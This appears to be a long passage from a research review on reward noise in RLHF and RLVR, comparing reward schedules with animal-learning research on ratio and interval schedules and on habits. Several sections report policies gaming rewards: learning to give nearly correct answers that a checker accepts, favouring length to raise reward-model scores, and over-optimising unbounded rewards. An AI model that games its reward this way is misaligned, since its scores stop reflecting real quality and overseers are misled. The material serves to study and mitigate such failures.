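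### Familiar tasks and leaked answers

A model may also have seen the test questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues attribute unreliable results in this field to such contamination. They checked for it by giving models the first 60% of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for the Operation questions in KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

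Wu and colleagues found that random rewards helped on the Operation questions, which shouldn't happen if contamination were the whole explanation. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
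| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help when a model is already strong on a task, as measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Qwen2.5-7B counts as strong on the Operation questions despite its first-attempt score of 27.2%. Their conclusion explains why Llama gained from random rewards on Operation but not on maths. But random rewards also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, where it was weak, and wrong labels lowered its score on another part of KOR-Bench, where it was strong.

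Memorised answers may still explain part of the gain on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the changes inside the model through which spurious rewards make it recall these answers. But the paper treats every question the model went from getting wrong to getting right during training as leaked, so it can't show how much of the gain came from memory.

### Labels that were really wrong

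Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the "wrong" labels that Shao and colleagues had used, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had generated. Of 20 random labels, eight were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers but only one on record, and others because the checker had failed to match the same answer in a different form.

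To clean the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the labels with these lists, first with a program and then with GPT-5 as a judge. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, revised its instructions to fix the errors they found, and repeated the process on new samples. The final sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data, leaving a dataset of 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

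Zhu and Kang then trained the same model with GRPO. Training on the wrong labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. Training on the wrong labels did no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the labels wrong, five alternative training algorithms all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data, including one that Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates.

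They call the earlier findings invalid, which seems too strong. Shao and colleagues had already found a gap of 5 points between wrong and correct labels, and cleaning the data widened it to 9. The policy trained on wrong labels still slightly outperformed the untrained model on first attempts, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both were allowed several. It also earned about two and a half times as much reward as the policy trained on correct labels, because it was learning to repeat mistakes it already tended to make. The results refute the claim that labels hardly matter, but not the finding that a policy can improve on some measures without correct ones.

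Real errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang also object that Lv and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, whereas a practical checker is deterministic and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. A frozen reward model is deterministic too, so experiments with random flips are also limited in what they can show about RLHF.

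### The threshold for a noisy checker

For random errors, Rad and colleagues derive an exact threshold at the point where the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, which makes J (the checker's ΔP) zero. Write p for the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, σ for the standard deviation of the reward and η for the learning rate. With only two kinds of answer, right and wrong, GRPO changes p at the rate

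dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

The expected update to the log-odds of a wrong answer is the advantage gap, J/σ, multiplied by p(1 − p). Multiplying by p(1 − p) again converts this update into a change in probability. All the other quantities are positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether that probability rises or falls.

The result assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and that the policy gives some right answers and some wrong ones. It also assumes fresh samples and steps too small for clipping to matter, so it leaves out the effect of clipping, which Shao and colleagues use to explain gains from random reward.

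A KL penalty replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual change. The share of wrong answers then settles below the reference policy's share if J is positive, at that share if J is zero, and above it if J is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They decided separately for each response whether to flip its verdict, and they used no KL penalty. The policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

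| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the direction the theory predicts, and random reward barely improved this model. But the collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large. By the equation, accuracy in that run should at first have changed at most a third as fast as in either run at 0.3, yet it moved much further. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, and that the training code gave no reward to those it cut off, which lowered J further. The runs were too short to confirm the prediction that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training.

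The two runs at 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The start of training explains this better than the account from Rad and colleagues, who link it to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear. Under that part of their theory, the checker that never rejects a right answer should do better, but it did worse. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for one that rejects 70% of right programs. The advantage gap, J/σ, is 0.68 for the first checker and 1.56 for the second. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found false positives more harmful, for agents rewarded by a model that compares images with instructions.

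### Random and consistent errors at the same rate

With half the questions flipped, Lv and colleagues' training collapsed. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's policy ended only a few points below the one trained on clean data. The experiments used different models and algorithms, but the two kinds of error also leave different amounts of contingency. A flipped verdict rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong label rewards only one of them. If a share w of the questions have wrong labels, and a share m of the policy's wrong answers match those labels, then

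ΔP = (1 − w) − w·m

provided that right answers are equally common for both groups of questions. With w at 0.5 and m at 0.4, ΔP is 0.3, whereas flipping half the questions makes it zero.

When every label is wrong, ΔP is −m, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that right answers will disappear. But their analysis treats each prompt separately, while a real policy applies what it learns on one question to others. The rewarded wrong answer differs from question to question, so the updates toward them have little in common. But rewarded responses often share the required format and the habit of reasoning in code, which are useful on nearly every question.

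The kind of wrong label matters too. Zhu and Kang also trained a policy on random labels, such as integers between 1 and 1,000, and its accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Training on the model's own wrong answers for every question had caused no such collapse. (A random label still rewards one particular answer, so it differs from a random reward.) Few responses match a random label, and normalisation may have made those few very influential. In a group of 16, a single rewarded response gets an advantage of 3.87.

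Consistent error was less harmful than inconsistent error here, but more dangerous in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, where the policy learned to give nearly correct answers that the checker always accepted. Consistent error is more dangerous when one behaviour earns undeserved reward on many prompts. A reward model's preference for length creates this problem because the policy can write longer answers to many prompts, whereas a wrong label for one maths problem affects only that problem.

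### Tests with learned reward models

Lv and colleagues also tested a learned reward model, which they trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences on open-ended questions. They used versions of it with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% to train Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 65% version by a net 25% of comparisons (wins minus losses). It beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4%, which is too small a margin to show a real difference with only 200 questions.

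This suggests that a policy can tolerate a moderately inaccurate reward model but not a very inaccurate one. However, the variance of the scores fell with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 and then 0.067, and Lv and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. They also didn't control what kind of mistakes the less accurate versions made. When they added a reward for reasoning phrases to responses that the 65% version had scored low, the gap shrank from 25% to 8%, so some of that version's errors could be offset without making the reward model more accurate.

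The experiments with checkers show that a policy can learn when ΔP is only 0.2 (in maths) or 0.3 (in programming), and that on a familiar task it may improve even when ΔP is zero. Improvement after RLHF therefore doesn't prove that the reward model scored good answers higher than bad ones. To show that, developers would also need to train the same policy on random scores and compare the results.

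To separate the two kinds of error, researchers could train two reward models with the same ranking accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses. One would learn from labels flipped at random, the other from labels flipped only in favour of longer answers. If the distinction between random and consistent error holds for learned rewards, a policy trained with the first model should improve slowly, while one trained with the second should mainly learn to write longer answers. None of these studies made that comparison.

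## Whether the reward resembles a ratio or an interval schedule

A measure such as ΔP gives the strength of the link between good answers and reward as a single number, but the link can weaken as answers get better. A policy might gain a lot of reward by turning a bad answer into a fair one and almost none by turning a fair one into an excellent one. Ratio and interval schedules differ in whether reward levels off like this. Psychologists describe the difference with feedback functions, curves that give the expected reward for each level of behaviour.

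### The two curves

On a ratio schedule, the reward rate R is the response rate B divided by the ratio N, the average number of responses per reward:

R = B / N

The random version gives every response the same chance of reward, 1/N, as Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) define it in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*. On a random-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a random wait that averages T, and the next response collects it. If the animal responds at random moments, that response comes 1/B later on average, so each reward takes T + 1/B in all:

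R = 1 / (T + 1/B) = B / (1 + TB)

The table compares the rewards per minute on these two schedules with free rewards that arrive once a minute whatever the animal does.

| Responses per minute | Ratio of 20 | One-minute interval | Free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

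Going from 10 to 20 responses a minute doubles the reward on the ratio schedule but adds only about 5% on the interval schedule. The slope of the interval curve is 1/(1 + TB)², which is 0.25 at one response a minute and 0.008 at ten, while the slope of the ratio line is always 0.05. The link between behaviour and reward is therefore stronger on the interval schedule only when the animal responds slowly.

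*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) compares an interval schedule to a flower whose nectar slowly returns after an insect drinks it all. A ratio schedule resembles foraging where the food never runs out and each attempt has the same chance of success.

The interval formula is an approximation because real animals respond in bursts. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* (Baum, 2025) replaces 1/B with a/B, where a is above one for an animal that alternates between bursts and pauses. When a is 2, going from 10 to 20 responses a minute raises the reward rate by 9% instead of 5%. *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues, 2021) tested the simpler formula for random responding, using 500 simulated one-hour sessions at each response rate. The formula accounted for at least 98.7%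 of the variation in reward rate at all six intervals tested. At the one-minute interval, the best of three rival formulas accounted for 86.4%.

In Baum's theory, the slope of the curve relating reward rate to activity rate determines how strongly a schedule favours one rate of activity over another. Similarly, the average policy-gradient update is the slope of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, so training does nothing to improve answers where better ones earn no more reward.

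### From lever presses to scored answers

No published work appears to map RLHF onto ratio and interval schedules, so the comparison rests on analysis rather than established results. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* starts its history of the field with B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning, the study of how consequences change behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) likens changes in a model's stated confidence over repeated trials to behaviour on variable-ratio schedules. However, it studied prompting, not training, and it suggests that the model may simply have been continuing a pattern in the text.

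Ratio and interval schedules don't translate directly to RLHF because RLHF has no clock and no response rate. The policy gives one response each time the training code samples one, so it can't get more reward by responding faster. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the whole response as a single action with a single reward. This makes RLHF a contextual bandit, in which each choice is rewarded separately and doesn't affect which situation comes next. The reward model also scores every response, whereas a ratio of 20 leaves 19 in 20 responses unrewarded. In that respect, RLHF is closest to a ratio of one with rewards of varying size.

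A policy can vary the quality of its responses, so quality is the nearest counterpart of response rate. The expected score at each level of quality then corresponds to the feedback function. The reward would resemble a ratio schedule if the expected score rose in a straight line with quality, and an interval schedule if it rose and then levelled off.

If answers are only good or bad, the graph of average reward against p, the share of a policy's answers that are good, is always a straight line. The earlier checker, which rewards 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, gives an average reward of 0.3 + 0.5p. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.1, as does raising it from 0.6 to 0.8. The slope is the checker's ΔP. It stays the same as long as the checker's error rates do, because one good answer doesn't use up the reward for the next. The curve can level off only when some good answers are better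 than others.

Reward can be unpredictable on both ratio and interval schedules. Psychologists call a schedule "variable" if the number of responses or the wait changes from one reward to the next. A judge might pass an answer with a probability equal to its quality, on a scale from zero to one. Nobody can predict a single verdict on an answer of middling quality, yet raising quality from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the expected reward, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Another judge might always give 0.95 to a fair answer and 1.00 to an excellent one. Its rewards are predictable, but making a fair answer excellent earns only about 5% more, as on an interval schedule.

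### Random error as a leaner ratio

If random flips reverse 20% of an otherwise perfect checker's verdicts, the average reward becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the proportion of correct answers. The slope falls from 1 to 0.6, as on a leaner ratio schedule, and the constant 0.2 arrives regardless of correctness. Because the relationship is still linear, this noise reduces the reward gained by improving and makes reward less predictable, but does not make the schedule interval-like.

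Baum reports that pigeons stop pecking on very lean ratio schedules, when food falls below about 0.4 deliveries a minute, but continue to peck at least somewhat on interval schedules however rare food becomes. A policy can't stop answering, so if the slope is small, it instead learns slowly or, under a KL penalty, stays close to the reference policy.

Randomly flipped preference labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, which bends the curve when developers fit each pair separately. But a reward model gives each answer one score, so the gaps between neighbouring answers add up. If most labelled pairs compare answers of similar quality and 20% of the labels are flipped, each small gap keeps nearly 60% of its size, and the curve from the worst answer to the best stays close to straight.

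When noise completely removes the link between behaviour and reward, all reward is free: it arrives whatever the model does. Schulz (2026) studied this extreme in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, the closest comparison between language models and experiments on animal learning. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, started with identical weights and played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy earned a reward with probability 0.9 for answering B and then A, and 0.1 for any other sequence. The other, "yoked" copy received the first copy's rewards whatever it answered.

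Schulz then trained both copies in each pair on a new task. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected net reward. The two copies in each pair had also practised different answers, so in a second experiment Schulz gave both the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers still learned another task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points.

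In the first game, the yoked copies later learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training. Uninformative reward therefore did little harm to later learning, and most of the difference came from the benefit of informative reward. Schulz suggests that a noisy grader would give part of this benefit, but the second experiment tested only rewards that always depended on the answers and rewards that never did. The experiments also used very small tasks, and they concern the strength of the link rather than the shape of the curve. Schulz leaves open whether rewards must depend on the answers or whether any consistent push would be enough. If it is, a reward model that consistently favours long answers might speed later learning as much as one that favours correct answers.

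### Offsets, surface features and the KL penalty

A prompt offset is reward that the policy receives whatever its response. It raises the whole feedback curve without changing its slope, and a per-prompt baseline subtracts it, so it wouldn't change the policy's behaviour. An animal has no such baseline. In Baum's account, food induces other activities that compete with lever pressing, so food delivered regardless of pressing could change the animal's behaviour.

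When a reward model favours a surface feature, reward depends strongly on the wrong behaviour. In the leap-year example, correctness adds 0.4 to the score while length and layout add 1.2. This is like giving a rat two levers on separate ratio schedules, where the lever the experimenter cares about delivers a third as much food. Unlike the rat, the policy can do both at once, by writing an answer that is long and correct. A plot of score against quality alone might show only a weak link, which could make reward seem hardly to depend on behaviour, although the policy can easily raise its score by writing more.

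In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained, reward levelled off as answers got longer. This limits how much a policy gains from making long answers even longer, but it doesn't weaken the link between quality and reward.

The KL penalty is a cost for departing from old behaviour. Schulz included a simpler cost, deducting 0.2 whenever a copy began with B, to stand for the effort of pressing a panel. The KL penalty differs because it grows as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Take the earlier example in which the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, a good answer scores 0.5 more than a poor one, and β is 0.1. If a poor answer scores zero, the average score minus the penalty changes like this:

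| Share of good answers | Average score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.199 |
| 90% | 0.450 | 0.274 |
| 94% | 0.470 | 0.276 |
| 99% | 0.495 | 0.273 |

The average score rises in a straight line, but the total levels off and then falls. On an interval schedule, responding faster brings smaller and smaller gains in the reward rate but never lowers it. The total is closer to the reward rate on a schedule that rewards a response only after a long enough pause, so that responding too fast loses reward. In simulations of one such schedule, Silveira and colleagues found that the reward rate rose to a peak and then declined. Only the shape is similar, because the policy loses reward for moving away from the reference policy, whether towards good answers or bad ones.

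### Scores that level off

Some developers flatten the reward curve deliberately. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward with an upper limit that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They take the response's score, subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and pass the difference through this function:

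reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r − r_ref]))

This reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference response. A lead of 0 points over the reference gives a reward of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The first point raises the reward about eight times as much as the fourth. Fu and colleagues don't mention animal schedules, but this is the clearest example of an interval-like curve in RLHF.

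The researchers flattened the top of the reward curve because they expected high scores to be the least trustworthy. In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared each trained policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for length. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on unmodified scores won 0.1% of comparisons, while the policy trained on flattened scores won 70.8%. The steady incentive to raise the unmodified score had led to severe over-optimisation.

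Flattening may not explain most of that difference. Rescaling the scores linearly, so that the lowest so far became 0 and the highest became 1, gave a win rate of 67.0%, even though the reward at any given moment still rose in a straight line. Limiting the size of the rewards seems to have mattered more than bending the curve, perhaps because very large rewards are hard for PPO's baseline network to predict. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which has no such network.

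GRPO can undo the flattening too, because with two responses per prompt its normalisation keeps only the sign of the gap between their rewards. In larger groups, normalisation restores the overall size of the gaps between scores, but not their relative sizes. The incentive disappears completely only when rewards are exactly tied.

The reference score determines where the curve levels off. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) studied a related method that uses the logarithm of the same function. Far below the reference score, this reward rises almost one point for every point of score, as on a ratio schedule. Four points above it, another point of score raises the reward by only about 0.01. If developers set the reference too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has much to learn, but if they set it too high, the policy never reaches the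 flat part.

A reward can also level off because the judge can't distinguish between good answers. A rubric score is commonly the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so every response that meets all of them scores 1. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two strong answers to a medical question that tied until the rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

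They also measured how often rubric scores agreed with a reference judge, GPT-4.1, about which of two answers was better. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, agreement was 66.2% for pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% for pairs from a stronger one. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of very good answers raised these figures to 68.9% and 49.2%. Ties counted as disagreements, so the 40.3% figure doesn't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. The stronger model's answers may also have been more alike, which would make any judge less reliable.

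These figures don't distinguish a flat curve from a wrong one, because they combine ties with reversed rankings. A calculation in a setting similar to the one Zhang and colleagues analyse shows why that matters. Suppose the reference policy's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and the score equals quality for the worst 60% of them. The best policy under the KL penalty then depends on how the reward model scores the other 40%:

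| Scores of the best 40% of answers | Average quality at β = 0.1 | Average quality as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All tied at 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Reversed order | 0.69 | 0.60 |

If a reward model gives the best answers equal scores, quality can rise only so far, but weakening the penalty doesn't lower it. Quality does fall as the penalty weakens if the model ranks those answers in reverse order. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained with the initial rubrics improved and then declined, so ties alone can't explain the results, and some worse answers must have scored higher than better ones.

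### How far the interval reading goes

The interval reading is most plausible late in training, when the policy may produce mostly answers that get nearly the same score from a rubric or a flattened reward, much as an animal already responding briskly on an interval schedule earns almost nothing by pressing faster. The learner's own behaviour can also hide a steep relation between behaviour and reward. Pérez and colleagues found that the correlation their rats experienced between response rate and reward rate approached zero with training, on both the ratio and the interval schedules. They point out that an animal that responds steadily has little chance to notice that responding faster would bring more reward. Similarly, a policy whose answers are all about equally good gets little information about what reward a better one would earn.

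Besides flattening the curve relating behaviour to reward, an interval schedule makes a response more likely to earn reward after a longer pause, because a reward has had more time to become available. RLHF has no counterpart to this effect of waiting, because a frozen reward model scores the same answer identically however recently the policy last earned a high score.

Pérez and colleagues used a special interval schedule that kept the average reward rate fixed but made the chance of reward nearly independent of the latest pause. Rats on this schedule pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule with a matched reward rate, while rats on an ordinary interval schedule pressed more slowly. In an earlier experiment, in which rats pulled a chain, the ratio schedule still produced faster responding than the special one. The evidence is therefore mixed, but a flat curve of reward rate against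 response rate may not be enough on its own to produce the slower responding seen on interval schedules.

When a reward model can't separate good answers by quality, the policy can usually still raise its reward in other ways. If two answers are equal in substance but the longer one scores slightly higher, training will favour length, especially under GRPO. The pressure to change may therefore remain strong, whereas an animal on an interval schedule has little reason to press faster.

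## Whether a weak link would make the policy habitual

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if an animal performs it because it wants a particular outcome and has learned that the action produces that outcome. In a habit, a familiar situation triggers the response even if the animal no longer wants the outcome. The two look identical while the animal wants the outcome, so psychologists tell them apart by making the outcome unwanted.

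### The devaluation test

Perez and Dickinson describe an early version of the test, which Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it delivered no pellets. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the earned pellet than if they had come to dislike the free one.

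The comparison with the free pellet shows that the rats didn't press less just because they had been ill. They also couldn't discover by pressing that the lever now brought food they disliked, because no pellets arrived during the test. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now unpleasant.

In the leap-year example, a policy might write headings and tables because it has learned that readers want them, or only because such answers earned reward. If a reader asked for one plain sentence, the first policy would write it, but the second might not.

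### Ratio schedules, interval schedules and free rewards

Several attempts in the 1970s to show that rats press levers for a goal had failed. All used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams tested whether the schedule explained the difference. To separate its effect from those of the chance that a press produced food and the amount of food, they used yoking, in which one animal's results determine the conditions for another.

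In the first comparison, each rat on an interval schedule had a partner on a ratio schedule whose presses produced food with the same probability. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats. In the second comparison, the interval rats received food at the rate the ratio rats had earned it. Devaluation again reduced pressing only in the ratio rats, even though each of their presses had been less likely to produce food. Other laboratories have since replicated the effect of the schedule many times.

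After devaluation, the ratio rats still pressed about as often as the interval rats. Perez and Dickinson infer that both groups had an equally strong habit, and that ratio training had added a goal-directed component on top of it.

In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and set the probability of water for each second. The first press in a second earned water with one probability, and a second without a press ended in free water with another. When the two probabilities were equal (ΔP = 0), the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned earlier.

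Perez and Dickinson point out that the extra water also takes time to drink, which leaves less time for pressing. A 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson avoids this problem. Rats first earned one kind of food with a probability of 0.05 per press, and then also got free food with the same probability in each second without a press. Rats pressed less when the free food was the same kind as the earned food than when it was different, although both groups had free food to eat.

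Neither experiment shows that free rewards produce habits, because a drop in pressing doesn't show that the remaining presses are habitual. Testing this would require devaluing the food after training with free rewards, and Perez and Dickinson knew of no such study in 2019. This is a serious gap for the comparison with RLHF, because free reward is the extreme case of label noise.

### The rate-correlation theory

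Perez and Dickinson's theory starts from the fact that reward rate depends on response rate differently under ratio and interval schedules. In the theory, an animal remembers how often it responded and how much reward it got in recent stretches of time, and the correlation between the two determines how goal-directed its behaviour is.

Suppose a rat presses 2, 6, 4 and 8 times in four successive periods. If every second press earns a reward, the rat gets 1, 3, 2 and 4 rewards, and the correlation between presses and rewards is 1. On an interval schedule, it might get 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the correlation is only 0.26. The model's simulated rats remember 20 periods of 20 seconds each. They combine the latest correlation with the average of earlier ones to give a goal-directed strength, g.

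A second system builds a habit strength, h. A rewarded press raises h in proportion to 1 − (g + h), the difference between the reward and what the two systems together predicted. An unrewarded press lowers it. The chance of pressing then rises with

I·g + h

where I is 1 while the animal wants the outcome and 0 once it doesn't. Devaluation removes the first term and leaves the habit. In the simulations, g reached about 0.4 by the third session on a ratio schedule but stayed close to zero on an interval schedule with the same probability of reward.

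The theory also explains why long training can turn an action into a habit. As h grows, the animal's pressing rate varies less, so it correlates less with reward and g falls. A choice between two levers should prevent this, because switching between them keeps the rate on each one varying. Kosaki and Dickinson tested this in 2010 with 20 sessions of interval training. Rats that had worked two levers for two foods pressed less for the devalued one, but rats that had worked a single lever and got the second food free did not.

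People also seem to be sensitive to this correlation. Pérez (2020), in *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate*, found that participants responded more on ratio than on interval schedules, whether he matched the schedules on the probability of reward or on its rate. But this result doesn't show whether people would stop responding if the reward lost its value.

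### Evidence against the theory

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested the theory by varying the correlation directly in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. In their first experiment, some rats experienced a strong correlation between response rate and reward rate on random-interval schedules, and others a weak one. Both groups pressed less after the reward was devalued. In the second experiment, rewards were sparser, and neither group pressed less after devaluation. The correlation made no difference to the effect of devaluation in either experiment, but the density of reward apparently did.

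A third experiment confirmed the effect of density. After moderate training, rats on a 15-second schedule were sensitive to devaluation and rats on a 45-second schedule were not. With longer training, the 45-second rats became sensitive too, although longer training usually makes behaviour more habitual.

Garr and colleagues discuss three other explanations: how uncertain the time of reward is, how probable reward is, and how soon it follows a response (contiguity). If an animal presses steadily on a random-interval schedule, the average wait from a press to the next reward is roughly the length of the interval, about 15 seconds on one schedule and 45 on the other. Contiguity therefore fits the effect of density. It also fits a finding Perez and Dickinson cite, that delaying food by 20 seconds abolished sensitivity to devaluation, but their own theory predicts this too.

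The effect of fixed intervals on habit has several possible explanations. In *Instrumental Uncertainty as a Determinant of Behavior Under Interval Schedules of Reinforcement*, DeRusso, Fan and colleagues (2010) trained mice on fixed or random intervals. Both groups were sensitive to devaluation after limited training, but only the fixed-interval mice remained so after more. This may be because the time of reward is more certain on a fixed interval. But animals on fixed intervals also pause after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, which keeps their response rate varying, as the correlation theory requires, and brings most presses closer to the reward. Either of these effects could also explain the result. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* suggests a fourth explanation, that attending to time prevents habit. Rats given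 cues that spared them from timing a fixed 60-second interval developed a habit, though the reward was no less predictable than without the cues.

Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats two levers in alternation, each with its own food. One group worked on 15-second schedules and earned about 1,400 rewards in total, and the other worked on 90-second schedules and earned about 470. After one food was devalued, only the second group pressed less for it, though the difference between the groups was uncertain (p = 0.09). In a second experiment, with the totals swapped, both groups pressed less for the devalued food. Habit therefore appeared only when rewards were both frequent and very numerous.

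This result fits poorly with the idea that a weak link produces habits. By the formula for interval schedules, at ten presses a minute one more press adds about 0.08 rewards on the 15-second schedule and 0.004 on the 90-second one. The habit formed on the 15-second schedule, where pressing made more difference to reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward strengthens both systems and that the habit eventually dominates. In a third experiment, where both levers earned the same food, devaluation reduced pressing more on the 15-second lever, but the rats still pressed that lever more than the other. This pattern fits their suggestion.

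The effect of long training is equally unsettled. Adams reported in 1982 that long training produced habits even on ratio schedules, but rats in several other experiments, the latest from 2021, remained goal-directed. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats on a random-interval schedule ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but not after 16. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed experimental attempts to induce habits in people. The 1983 finding about schedules is well replicated, but the claim that a weak correlation causes it is too uncertain to apply to language models by analogy alone.

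### What a policy update strengthens

Even if the theory is right about rats, it applies to RLHF only if training contains something like the two systems. At first sight, it contains only the habit system. A policy-gradient update moves the policy in the direction that makes the response more likely, scaled by the reward minus a baseline, much as the habit system multiplies a learning rate by the reward minus a prediction. The update has no term corresponding to I, the current value of the outcome.

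The update does register a correlation of sorts. Because the direction ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses, the average update for a prompt equals the covariance between reward and that direction:

E[(r − b) · ∇log π] = Cov(r, ∇log π)

where b is the baseline. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the reward, which brings it closer to a correlation. But the covariance determines how much the policy changes, not whether a goal or a habit controls the response. When behaviour stops varying, the covariance falls to zero, as the correlation does for an overtrained rat. In the rat, goal-directed control then fades. In the policy, the update stops and everything it has learned remains.

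Random noise shrinks the covariance, so the trained policy stays closer to the reference policy. If the reference policy already follows instructions well, a weak link could leave the trained policy more responsive to changes in what the reader wants.

In the earlier example, the reward model scores the long leap-year answer 0.8 higher and, with β at 0.1, the best policy gives that answer 99.7% of the time. We now assume that a prompt asking for brevity lowers the log-odds of a long answer by 4, both before and after training. The table compares this policy with one trained on noisy labels that halved the reward gap.

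| Reward gap | Long answers, ordinary prompt | Long answers, brevity requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 10% |

The request had the same effect on both policies in log-odds. The policy with the stronger link looks far more habitual only because the two had different starting points. In this calculation, training adds the same preference for length regardless of what the user requests, but real training may not.

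### Habits that need no reward

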